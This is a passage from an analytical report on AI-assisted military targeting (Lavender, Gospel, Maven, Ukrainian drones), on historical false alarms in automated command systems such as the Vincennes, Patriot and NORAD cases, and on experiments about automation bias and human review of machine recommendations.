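The two sides disagree partly about what to call the software and partly about how it was used. On its use, one side may be describing the rules and the other what officers did. An army's written rules can require an independent examination of each name even if an officer with dozens to clear spends 20 seconds on each. The accounts of six anonymous officers are not enough to establish how common that was. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open could show this, but the army has not published them.

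Another Israeli system, known in English as the Gospel, recommends buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said it produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas Israel had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. The army reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the later Gaza war, or about 429 a day. That is faster than the American average of 342 a day in Iran, even though Gaza is a tiny fraction of Iran's size.

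A reviewer can check the Gospel's targets by looking at a recent picture of the building, which is the kind of check that Minab needed. Lavender's targets are harder to verify because membership of an armed group is not visible from the air. A reviewer would have to read messages, contacts and reports about the person, so a 20-second review is a much weaker check on a person than on a tank in a field.

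The number of civilians killed also depended on how many deaths commanders were willing to accept. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. The army says it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. If the sources are right, many civilians would have died even if the target list had been perfectly accurate, because commanders had decided in advance to accept those deaths.

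### Ukraine's many reviewers

Ukraine's defence ministry reports more than 6,600 enemy targets hit each day, about 19 times the American average in Iran. No single headquarters reviews these targets. A single team would have only 13 seconds for each. Most drone crews see their own target through a camera, and if 1,000 crews shared the work equally, each would have more than three and a half hours per hit. A very high rate of strikes is therefore compatible with a person looking at each one, if enough people take part. The figure comes from a government at war and covers everything from soldiers to vehicles, so it is better evidence of the scale of the fighting than of the quality of decisions.

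AI has a narrower role in many of these attacks. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, describes drones whose software takes over for the final approach after an operator has picked the target. The software raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, mainly because jamming near the target no longer stopped them. A person still chooses the target, but may be unable to call off the strike in the last seconds if a civilian appears.

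Ukrainian developers are more cautious about letting software find targets. In an article by Livingstone that Air Force Times also carried, drone maker Matviyuk said that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The Ukrainian ministry's figure for its own detector is 70 percent. The two figures may describe different software or different ways of counting, and neither would include camouflaged vehicles that nobody found.

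Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone said it leaves the final decision to strike to a person. Companies have commercial reasons to say this to foreign reporters, but Matviyuk's complaint about missed targets makes the claim more credible. Even a force under great pressure to act quickly can have a practical reason to keep people involved, because they recognise things the software does not. That reason will weaken as detectors improve.

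### Somalia before and after Maven

Accounts of individual strikes cannot show whether AI makes war more or less dangerous for civilians overall. The monitoring group Airwars tried to find out by comparing US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes the arrival date from Katrina Manson's history of the project. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main results, which cover strikes Airwars attributes to the United States and the minimum number of civilians killed.

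| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | over 1 in 5 | |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians if each had remained as deadly as before. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The earlier rate of 1 in 7 represents only about nine strikes, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably.

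The US government was changing its rules for strikes at the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, even without new software.

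The timing suggests that the rules mattered a great deal. Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017) described a sharp rise in November, a month before Maven arrived. The Soufan Center counts 31 publicly reported strikes in 2017 and 45 in 2018. If nearly all the 2017 strikes followed the March order, there were up to 3.4 a month under the looser rules without Maven, and nearly 4 a month in 2018 with it. These counts are not directly comparable with Airwars' figures because they leave out strikes that the military did not announce. But they suggest that less of the increase could be due to Maven.

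Shabibi finds no evidence that AI reduced harm, but acknowledges that the data cannot establish how much harm it caused. This conclusion is more limited than the headline of the article in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, might suggest. The same confounders also make it impossible to tell whether AI reduced harm. Maven could have made individual strikes more accurate while looser rules made them more dangerous, and the totals would not separate the two effects. Palantir maintains that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its statement includes no data on Somalia.

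A better comparison would be between strikes made with and without Maven, under the same rules and in similar places. Outside researchers cannot make this comparison because the military keeps secret which strikes used the software. Even a simple record of which detections led to which attacks would help.

One such link, from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, became public in 2026. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A survivor, Barakat, lost an arm and said the three were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

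If Barakat's account is true, the detector correctly detected a vehicle on the road, which would count as a success in a test of its accuracy. The mistake came afterwards, when someone had to decide within moments, during a raid, whether the people in the vehicle were fighters.

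## Accidents and false alarms in earlier automated command systems

Armed forces had trouble with fast detection long before Maven. Warships, missile batteries and nuclear warning centres have used computers to track objects for decades, and some of their failures are documented in official investigations or declassified memos. These give far more detail than the leaks about Minab on what was on the screen, what people believed and how long they had.

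### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the southern Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis system tracked many aircraft at once and recorded its own data and its operators' actions. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) used these recordings to reconstruct the airliner's seven-minute flight.

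| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | Labelled it unidentified and assumed hostile |
| 06:50 | The aircraft approaching, about 40 miles away | Picked up a military code and identified an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
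| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain decided to wait |
| 06:53–06:54 | 15 to 9 miles away, still climbing | An operator repeatedly reported that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | Above 13,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | Missiles hit at 13,500 feet | |

The mistake about the type of aircraft began with a real signal. An operator had pointed the ship's interrogator, which asks aircraft for an identifying code, at the Iranian airfield and left it there as the airliner flew on. The interrogator may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was sending only an ordinary air-traffic code. Standing orders also required ships in the region to assume that every aircraft coming from Iran was an enemy, so the crew were looking for proof that this one was harmless.

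The mistake about altitude had no such excuse, because the operator's console showed the height increasing. Navy medical experts suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects data that don't fit. Captain Will Rogers relied on a senior air-defence adviser, who passed on the reports without looking at the same figures on his own console. "I had no reason to doubt them", the adviser testified. The senior officers' large displays could not show live altitude, so nobody could spot the contradiction by glancing up.

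Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before deciding to fire, and spent most of that time directing a gunfight with Iranian small boats. The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation both defended his decision, but disagreed about how much the reported altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, because a hostile aircraft could still have attacked from the airliner's actual altitude.

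The crew's false belief persisted after the engagement. Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving, flying at more than 500 mph, and outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which showed that all three were wrong.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer in Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, misidentified friendly aircraft. Patriot crews, who expected mainly ballistic missiles, shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

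The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. British investigators found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The exchange of codes that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed. MIT Technology Review explains that a Patriot control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons. An operator who sees a missile icon cannot tell from it why the computer classified the object as a missile.

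The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot batteries had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. According to SpaceNews, the panel also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar with other battlefield sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as describing the identification problem as "not exactly a surprise".

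Giving operators a larger role would not have been enough without better training. For 12 years the Army had taught Patriot officers to focus on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The same panel called Patriot a "substantial success" because it had apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. With the two friendly aircraft it hit, that would make 11 targets, 18 percent of them friendly. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory also puts friendly fire at 18 percent of engagements and calls that share unacceptable.

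### The NORAD alarm of 1979

NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979 its screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack, as did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

In a report for President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that a simulated attack meant for testing had got into NORAD's live warning system. In the White House memo *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) recommended giving the report to the president. The simulation was realistic enough that NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise it as false. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from satellites and some radars, and within 60 seconds officers there saw that these data did not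 match NORAD's warning. For example, NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the radars had detected none. Brown wrote that officers conclusively dismissed the attack in under six minutes.

Popular accounts often say that a technician loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had somehow transferred its output to the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists also describes nuclear bomber crews boarding their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated.

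Brown had reason to reassure the president, and his account may make the episode sound more orderly than it was. According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way. That is difficult to reconcile with Brown's claim that the warning was conclusively dismissed in less than six minutes.

### The faulty chip of 1980

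NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of attacking missiles. The number was normally zero, and the message served to show that the line was working. In 1980 a faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. The analyst Pavel Podvig, on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), pieced together the main alarm, on 3 June, from official accounts that do not always agree:

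- **02:25** SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200.
- **02:27** SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.
- **02:28** NORAD reported that no sensor had detected an attack. SAC's screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.
- **02:31** SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **02:37** The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.
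- **02:39** The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command posts. Soon afterwards the screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed.
- **02:49** The duty officer raised the conference to a higher level, which brought in more senior people.
- **02:51** Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.
- **02:54** NORAD formally confirmed that there was no attack.
- **02:58** SAC ended its alert.

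Officers doubted the warning within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). NORAD's own screen never showed the false figures because its data arrived by another route, so calling NORAD gave officers an independent check.

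The bomber crews started their engines anyway. Brown explained to Carter, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers could escape if the attack proved real. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat, but under standing procedures it also triggered the launch of the airborne command post. Podvig considers their explanation far too generous and sees no good reason for calling the conference.

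On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers reappeared and SAC started its aircraft engines again. NORAD rejected the warning within about four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. Afterwards, SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

Podvig argues that the episode shows a human in the loop guarantees little, because operators gave weight to random numbers even though they had better data in front of them. Podvig also asks what would have happened if an AI system had produced a plausible assessment instead of random numbers. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

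Sources disagree about the date of the best-known story about these alarms. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reportedly got a call at 3 a.m. about 2,200 incoming missiles and was a minute from waking the president when another call cancelled the warning. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Inter Press Service, 2019) places the call in November 1979, but the version published a month later (Kimball, 2019) moves it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, since that alarm began at 2:25 a.m. and its false figures of 200 and 2,020 add up to 2,220, close to the number in the story. However, the story comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, who blamed exercise tapes, which caused the 1979 alarm.

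### Stanislav Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet and Russian cases rest on weaker evidence, mainly interviews and press reports. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later said he had doubted the warning because five missiles were too few for a first strike and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, detected none. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

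Petrov's job was to assess the warning and pass it on. The country's leaders would decide whether to launch, though Gizmodo and many other retellings credit Petrov with the decision not to. His judgment still mattered, because some of those leaders feared a Western first strike that autumn, according to Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). Nobody can know what they would have done with a different report. Podvig accepts that Petrov "apparently" reasoned from the small number of missiles, but adds that the story is a bit more complicated.

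On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a research rocket for a possible missile attack. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, and its early flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the rocket's course showed that it was not heading for Russia. The briefcase let Yeltsin follow events and consult his commanders. Its activation is not evidence that he was about to order a strike, although some retellings say he was.

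### Testing the pattern

People were present in all these cases, so their presence cannot explain why only some ended in disaster. The cases differed most clearly in how much time people had, whether they compared the warning with separate data, and whether they could undo their first step.

| Case | Time to judge | Separate data | First step | In combat? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | about 4 minutes | On the console, not checked | Fire | Yes | Airliner shot down |
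| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | about 1 minute | Identification codes failed | Fire | Yes | Aircraft shot down |
| NORAD, 1979 | under 6 minutes (Brown) | Satellites and radars | Launch fighters | No | Warning dismissed |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 33 minutes until the alert ended | Satellites and radars | Start engines | No | Warning dismissed |
| Petrov, 1983 | minutes | Radars, some minutes later | Report to superiors | No | Warning dismissed |
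| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | minutes | The rocket's later course | Alert leaders | No | Warning dismissed |

Time alone is a poor explanation for the different outcomes. Rogers had about four minutes, not much less than the officers of 1979 needed. But those officers could give the warning their full attention, and teams at different command posts were looking at separate sensors. On the Vincennes, one crew was fighting gunboats while also assessing the aircraft. Three other people on watch supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently, so the four accounts may have reflected a single mistake.

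The nuclear crews could also act before they were sure, because a pilot who has started an engine can shut it down again. Reversible steps give crews more time, but they still carry risk. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and raise their own alert in response. A US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

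The second-to-last column suggests a rival explanation, that warnings are easier to dismiss in peacetime. Both disasters happened in combat, and all the dismissed warnings came in peacetime, when a surprise attack seemed unlikely. The officers of 1979 may have trusted the satellites, which had detected no launch, partly because they did not expect a war. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false warnings could have had worse results in a crisis or during a Soviet missile test. Petrov's case counts somewhat against this explanation, since 1983 was a tense year, but six cases are too few to separate the effects of good sensors and calm. The experiments on automation bias can vary such conditions one at a time.

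### Cases that nobody wrote up

Historians remember these incidents because they were frightening or deadly. A crew that correctly identifies an airliner rarely prompts a formal investigation. The day before the Iran Air disaster, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 without firing, and Fogarty's report mentions the encounter only as background. Without a count of such encounters, nobody can say how often crews under such pressure judge correctly.

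Crews can also die because they wait to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, whose crew did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains need not wait to be shot at, and Rogers was following those rules 14 months later. Looking only at wrongful shootdowns would suggest that crews should wait longer before firing, but the Stark attack on its own supports the opposite lesson.

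Nuclear warning is a partial exception because some counts exist. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980 American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to the higher-level threat assessment, and none led to the final conference, which would have included the president.

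Declassified notes describe a few warnings that officers resolved quickly. In June 1978 a conference traced a warning to a computer mistake in seven minutes (Odom, 1978, *Daily Report Item*). In March 1980 officers took five minutes to establish that two Soviet missiles would land in Kamchatka, according to the White House's *Daily Report Item*. The system therefore dealt with far more false warnings than the famous cases suggest. The officers' performance is reassuring, but they also had many chances to make a mistake.

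The count excludes the kind of fault that caused the 1980 alarms. NORAD estimated that its computers or communications equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but it kept no record of these incidents before June 1980. Brown told Carter that the Pentagon should be "brutally honest internally" while making its repairs "with a minimum of publicity". The chip's first false alarm, on 28 May 1980, showed 9,000 missiles on a screen for a few seconds, and the public did not learn of it until 2012.

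## Experiments on people who supervise automated advice

Psychologists can put volunteers in a simulator and change one condition at a time, whereas an investigator cannot rerun the Vincennes engagement with a calmer crew. These experiments help to separate four ways in which a person can be in the loop without controlling the outcome.

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission (accepting a wrong output) and errors of omission (missing what the machine did not flag). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that this bias erodes a user's ability to control an AI system. People who only watch a system work lose track of the situation and are slow to take over when the system fails. Over months or years, they also lose skill at tasks they stop practising because software does them. Under time pressure, even a skilled and attentive person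 may not be able to check the system's output.

These problems need different remedies, because more time won't help an officer who never opens the evidence, and a lecture on automation bias won't help one who has only 20 seconds. Alberdi (2009), writing about computer aids in health care, objects to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single fault that training or new procedures can fix, when those remedies do not address all of the causes.

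### Missed events and wrong instructions

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map.

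Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
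| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

On average, students with the aid followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by glancing at another part of the screen. Only one student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six.

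Over all 100 events in the 1999 experiment, students with the aid did better than those without it. According to the article's abstract, the unaided group did better, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about six. If each error it caused had mattered twice as much as each error it prevented, the students would have been better off without it.

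Participants estimated that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, so they did not rely on it because they overrated it. Lack of time is not an obvious explanation either. Events came every 40 seconds on average, about the pace of 80 strike recommendations an hour, but checking a gauge takes much less time than checking a target. However, the joystick task competed for their attention throughout.

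People might follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they see it and trust the computer more. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written problem in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about which aircraft engine to shut down, and told them how reliable each source was. Students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator happened mainly because people didn't look at the contrary evidence.

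This is a reason to put contrary evidence beside a recommendation instead of one click away. If a building is labelled "headquarters", for example, the display could show the latest image and the date of the last check next to that label. But the written problem was much calmer than a real emergency, so the results may overstate how well people weigh evidence once they have seen it.

### Taking over after a failure

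Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a navigation task in which an expert system, a program built on specialists' rules, helped people decide. When the system failed, people who had poor awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions themselves. The likely cause was the change from active to passive work, since people take in less when they watch a decision than when they make it. The amount of awareness people lost depended on how much control they kept.

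*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, explored intermediate arrangements that leave people part of the task. For example, software at a headquarters could find the aircraft within range, and an officer could choose among them. The officer would then already know where the aircraft were if the software stopped working. This arrangement would sacrifice some of the speed of full automation.

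Loss of awareness matters most to a person on the loop, who is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. Suppose an officer needs three minutes to work out what a group of drones is doing, and the drones will attack in two. Even with a working stop button, the officer would have to guess whether to press it.

A good briefing can restore lost awareness within minutes, but not a lost skill. An hour-long experiment is too short to show skill loss, so the better evidence comes from cases such as the Patriot crews, whose ability to track aircraft declined over 12 years. The obvious remedy is regular practice without the software, which takes training time but does not delay decisions in battle.

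### Missile displays and deadlines

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, studied a problem closer to military command. The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, and the Navy expected to launch as many as 128 in one strike. When a new target appeared, someone would have to choose which missile to divert.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain trained 64 engineering students for about 90 minutes and then gave them a printed grid of missiles and targets. Each student made one choice with recommendations and one without. The recommendations appeared as circles shaded to show how well each missile suited the target. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

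Students decided faster with recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. They spent no more time on wrong recommendations than on right ones, so the conflict with the briefing apparently didn't make them stop and think.

In response, the designers decided that the software would still rule out missiles that could not do the job, which would be tedious to check by hand, but for the time being would not recommend one of the rest. This removed the risk of following a bad recommendation, but it also lost the time the recommendations had saved.

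In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave participants five minutes to match missiles to missions, by hand or with an automatic tool. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The change doubled the odds that people would use the tool more, but the quality of their plans did not drop significantly.

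Relying on software under pressure can therefore be sensible. The best performer in the rushed version accepted the tool's plan as good enough, then improved it by changing a pair of missiles. With only 16 usable participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of quality. The tool's plans also always met the basic constraints, so the experiment did not test how hurried people handle a wrong plan.

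None of these experiments varied how many recommendations a person had to handle in an hour, so they cannot show at what rate an officer's review stops being useful.

### Knowledge of AI and changes of mind

In the largest experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed each person ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. After answering, people usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

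People with a moderate background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, relied on the AI most. They changed their answers after AI advice 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI can think they understand it without knowing where it fails.

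The rate of switching is an imperfect measure of bias, because people should change their minds when the advice is right. Participants also had good reason to consider a second opinion, since on average they got only 2.65 of five practice aircraft right, little better than a coin toss. Stronger evidence comes from people who did badly in practice, among whom those with more background in AI used the algorithm's advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

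People also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them both less time and a worse view of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

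Cadets had more education in AI and more military training, but the study cannot show that either caused the difference. They were also much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent. Adjusting for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. Some participants in the missile-planning study refused to use the automatic tool because they did not know how it worked and thought they could do better. The researchers had the impression that these people suffered most when the priorities changed. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the tool but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

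Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials and members of the public did so in 45 percent. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the cadets' total of 516 trials apparently includes those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. That total is close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524).

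In Skitka's simulator experiment, having a person in charge improved the results only slightly. Acting alone, the aid would have got 88 of the 100 events right. With a student in charge, the score was 88.7. The students correctly handled 5.6 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but failed on five of the 88 that it got right, perhaps through slowness or inattention as well as distrust.

In general, a reviewer raises accuracy only if

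error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of good advice lost

The students caught 47 percent of errors but went wrong on 5.6 percent of the events where the advice was good, so they would improve a system only if it failed more than about 11 percent of the time. If an aid failed on four events in 100, students performing at the same rates would correct about two errors and introduce about five. Together, they and the aid would get about 92 events right, compared with 96 for the aid alone.

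Even 92 may be optimistic. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

A lower score does not always mean that the person should be removed, because one kind of mistake can do much more harm than the other. Wrongly rejecting a strike on a warehouse may delay it by a day, while wrongly approving one on a school kills children. A reviewer who stops half of the wrong strikes could be worth having even if they delay many correct ones. Wrong rejections are more serious when a missile is approaching a ship, because rejecting a correct warning can kill the crew.

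### The pull towards acting

A person who reviews a recommendation carefully may still feel that doing something is better than doing nothing. Project Ploughshares quotes the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, who warn of a "cognitive action bias", a tendency to act even when inaction would lead to a better result. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that this bias could also lead people to favour systems with striking results over others that are militarily more useful.

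Decision-support software could strengthen this tendency. An officer who is shown three ways to strike a vehicle may compare only those three, even though the best choice may be to keep watching, an option the software might not list.

Skitka found an action bias in two more written problems. In one, 61 students imagined running a nuclear plant where only the computer or only the gauges indicated overheating. The questions balanced the stated reliability of the two sources, so students with no preference for acting would have shut down the reactor about half the time. The 61 students shut it down in about 68 percent of cases, whichever source gave the warning. The bias was stronger when failing to act could release radiation.

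The other problem was about a car that might have engine trouble. Students tended to stop in a safe neighbourhood, even when the advice to stop came from the less reliable source. This preference disappeared in a dangerous neighbourhood.

These results suggest that people act more readily when acting looks safe and waiting looks dangerous. Shutting down a reactor and stopping a car are cautious actions, so the results do not show that people would be equally ready to launch a missile. But a commander may also see a strike as the safe choice if waiting endangers friendly troops while a mistaken strike would endanger strangers.

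There is also evidence of the opposite tendency. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action. An officer who expects blame for a wrongful strike might therefore hesitate, though one whose superiors count targets might not. None of these experiments tested which tendency is stronger in a headquarters, but adding "wait and look again" to every list of options would at least present inaction as a choice.

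### Which remedies worked

Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students in the flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, and most did not work. Other studies give partial evidence on a few more. Only the Tomahawk experiment measured how much extra time a remedy took, so the last column describes what each would require.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| Training about both kinds of error | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6; missed events did not fall | Training beforehand |
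| Training that people must verify every instruction | No significant effect | A check for each instruction, if people obey |
| The word "Verify" beside each instruction | No significant effect | Almost none |
| A second crew member | No significant effect | A second person's time |
| Saying how well tested the adviser is | Cadets followed "extensively tested" advisers nearly twice as often; the comparable public did not | Seconds |
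| Showing the options without a recommendation | Removes the recommendation that misled students | Slower decisions |
| A judgment before the advice appears | Not compared with advice first | At least one unaided judgment |

Training students about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they accepted by a third, but they still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions. The training did not reduce omissions, perhaps because an aid that stays silent gives no cue to start checking. A separate program that looks for missed events might help more, provided it doesn't miss the same events as the aid.

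Adding a second crew member may not have helped because Skitka had given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to work on, and both people saw the same aid on the same screen. Research on groups also finds that people often try less hard when they share a task. A reviewer with separate information and no other duties might do better, as did the officers who compared NORAD's warning with direct sensor data.

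Describing an adviser as well tested helps only if the description is accurate. In the aircraft experiment, the advice was equally likely to be wrong whether the adviser was described as "extensively tested" or still in training, so cadets who trusted the label gained nothing. A confidence score on a targeting screen has the same limitation. If the software assigns 95 percent confidence to target identifications that are correct only 80 percent of the time, displaying the score will increase misplaced trust.

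Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

All participants in the aircraft experiments gave an answer before seeing any advice. They followed wrong advice at adjusted rates of 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, far below the 65 percent in Skitka's simulator. This difference fits the idea that committing to an answer first protects people from bad advice, but the tasks differ too much to prove it. People attached to their first answer may also reject a good correction.

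This remedy uses up much of the time the software saves a headquarters, because an officer must assess targets unaided. If each unaided assessment takes ten minutes, assessing 100 targets would take nearly 17 hours. Assessing a random ten of them would take 100 minutes and would still show how often the officer and the software disagree.

Making people answer for their decisions is another common proposal. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested it on professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Some pilots also remembered confirming signals that had never appeared. An officer could therefore sincerely but wrongly report having checked a target, which is another reason to keep logs.

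### Students, cadets and wartime staffs

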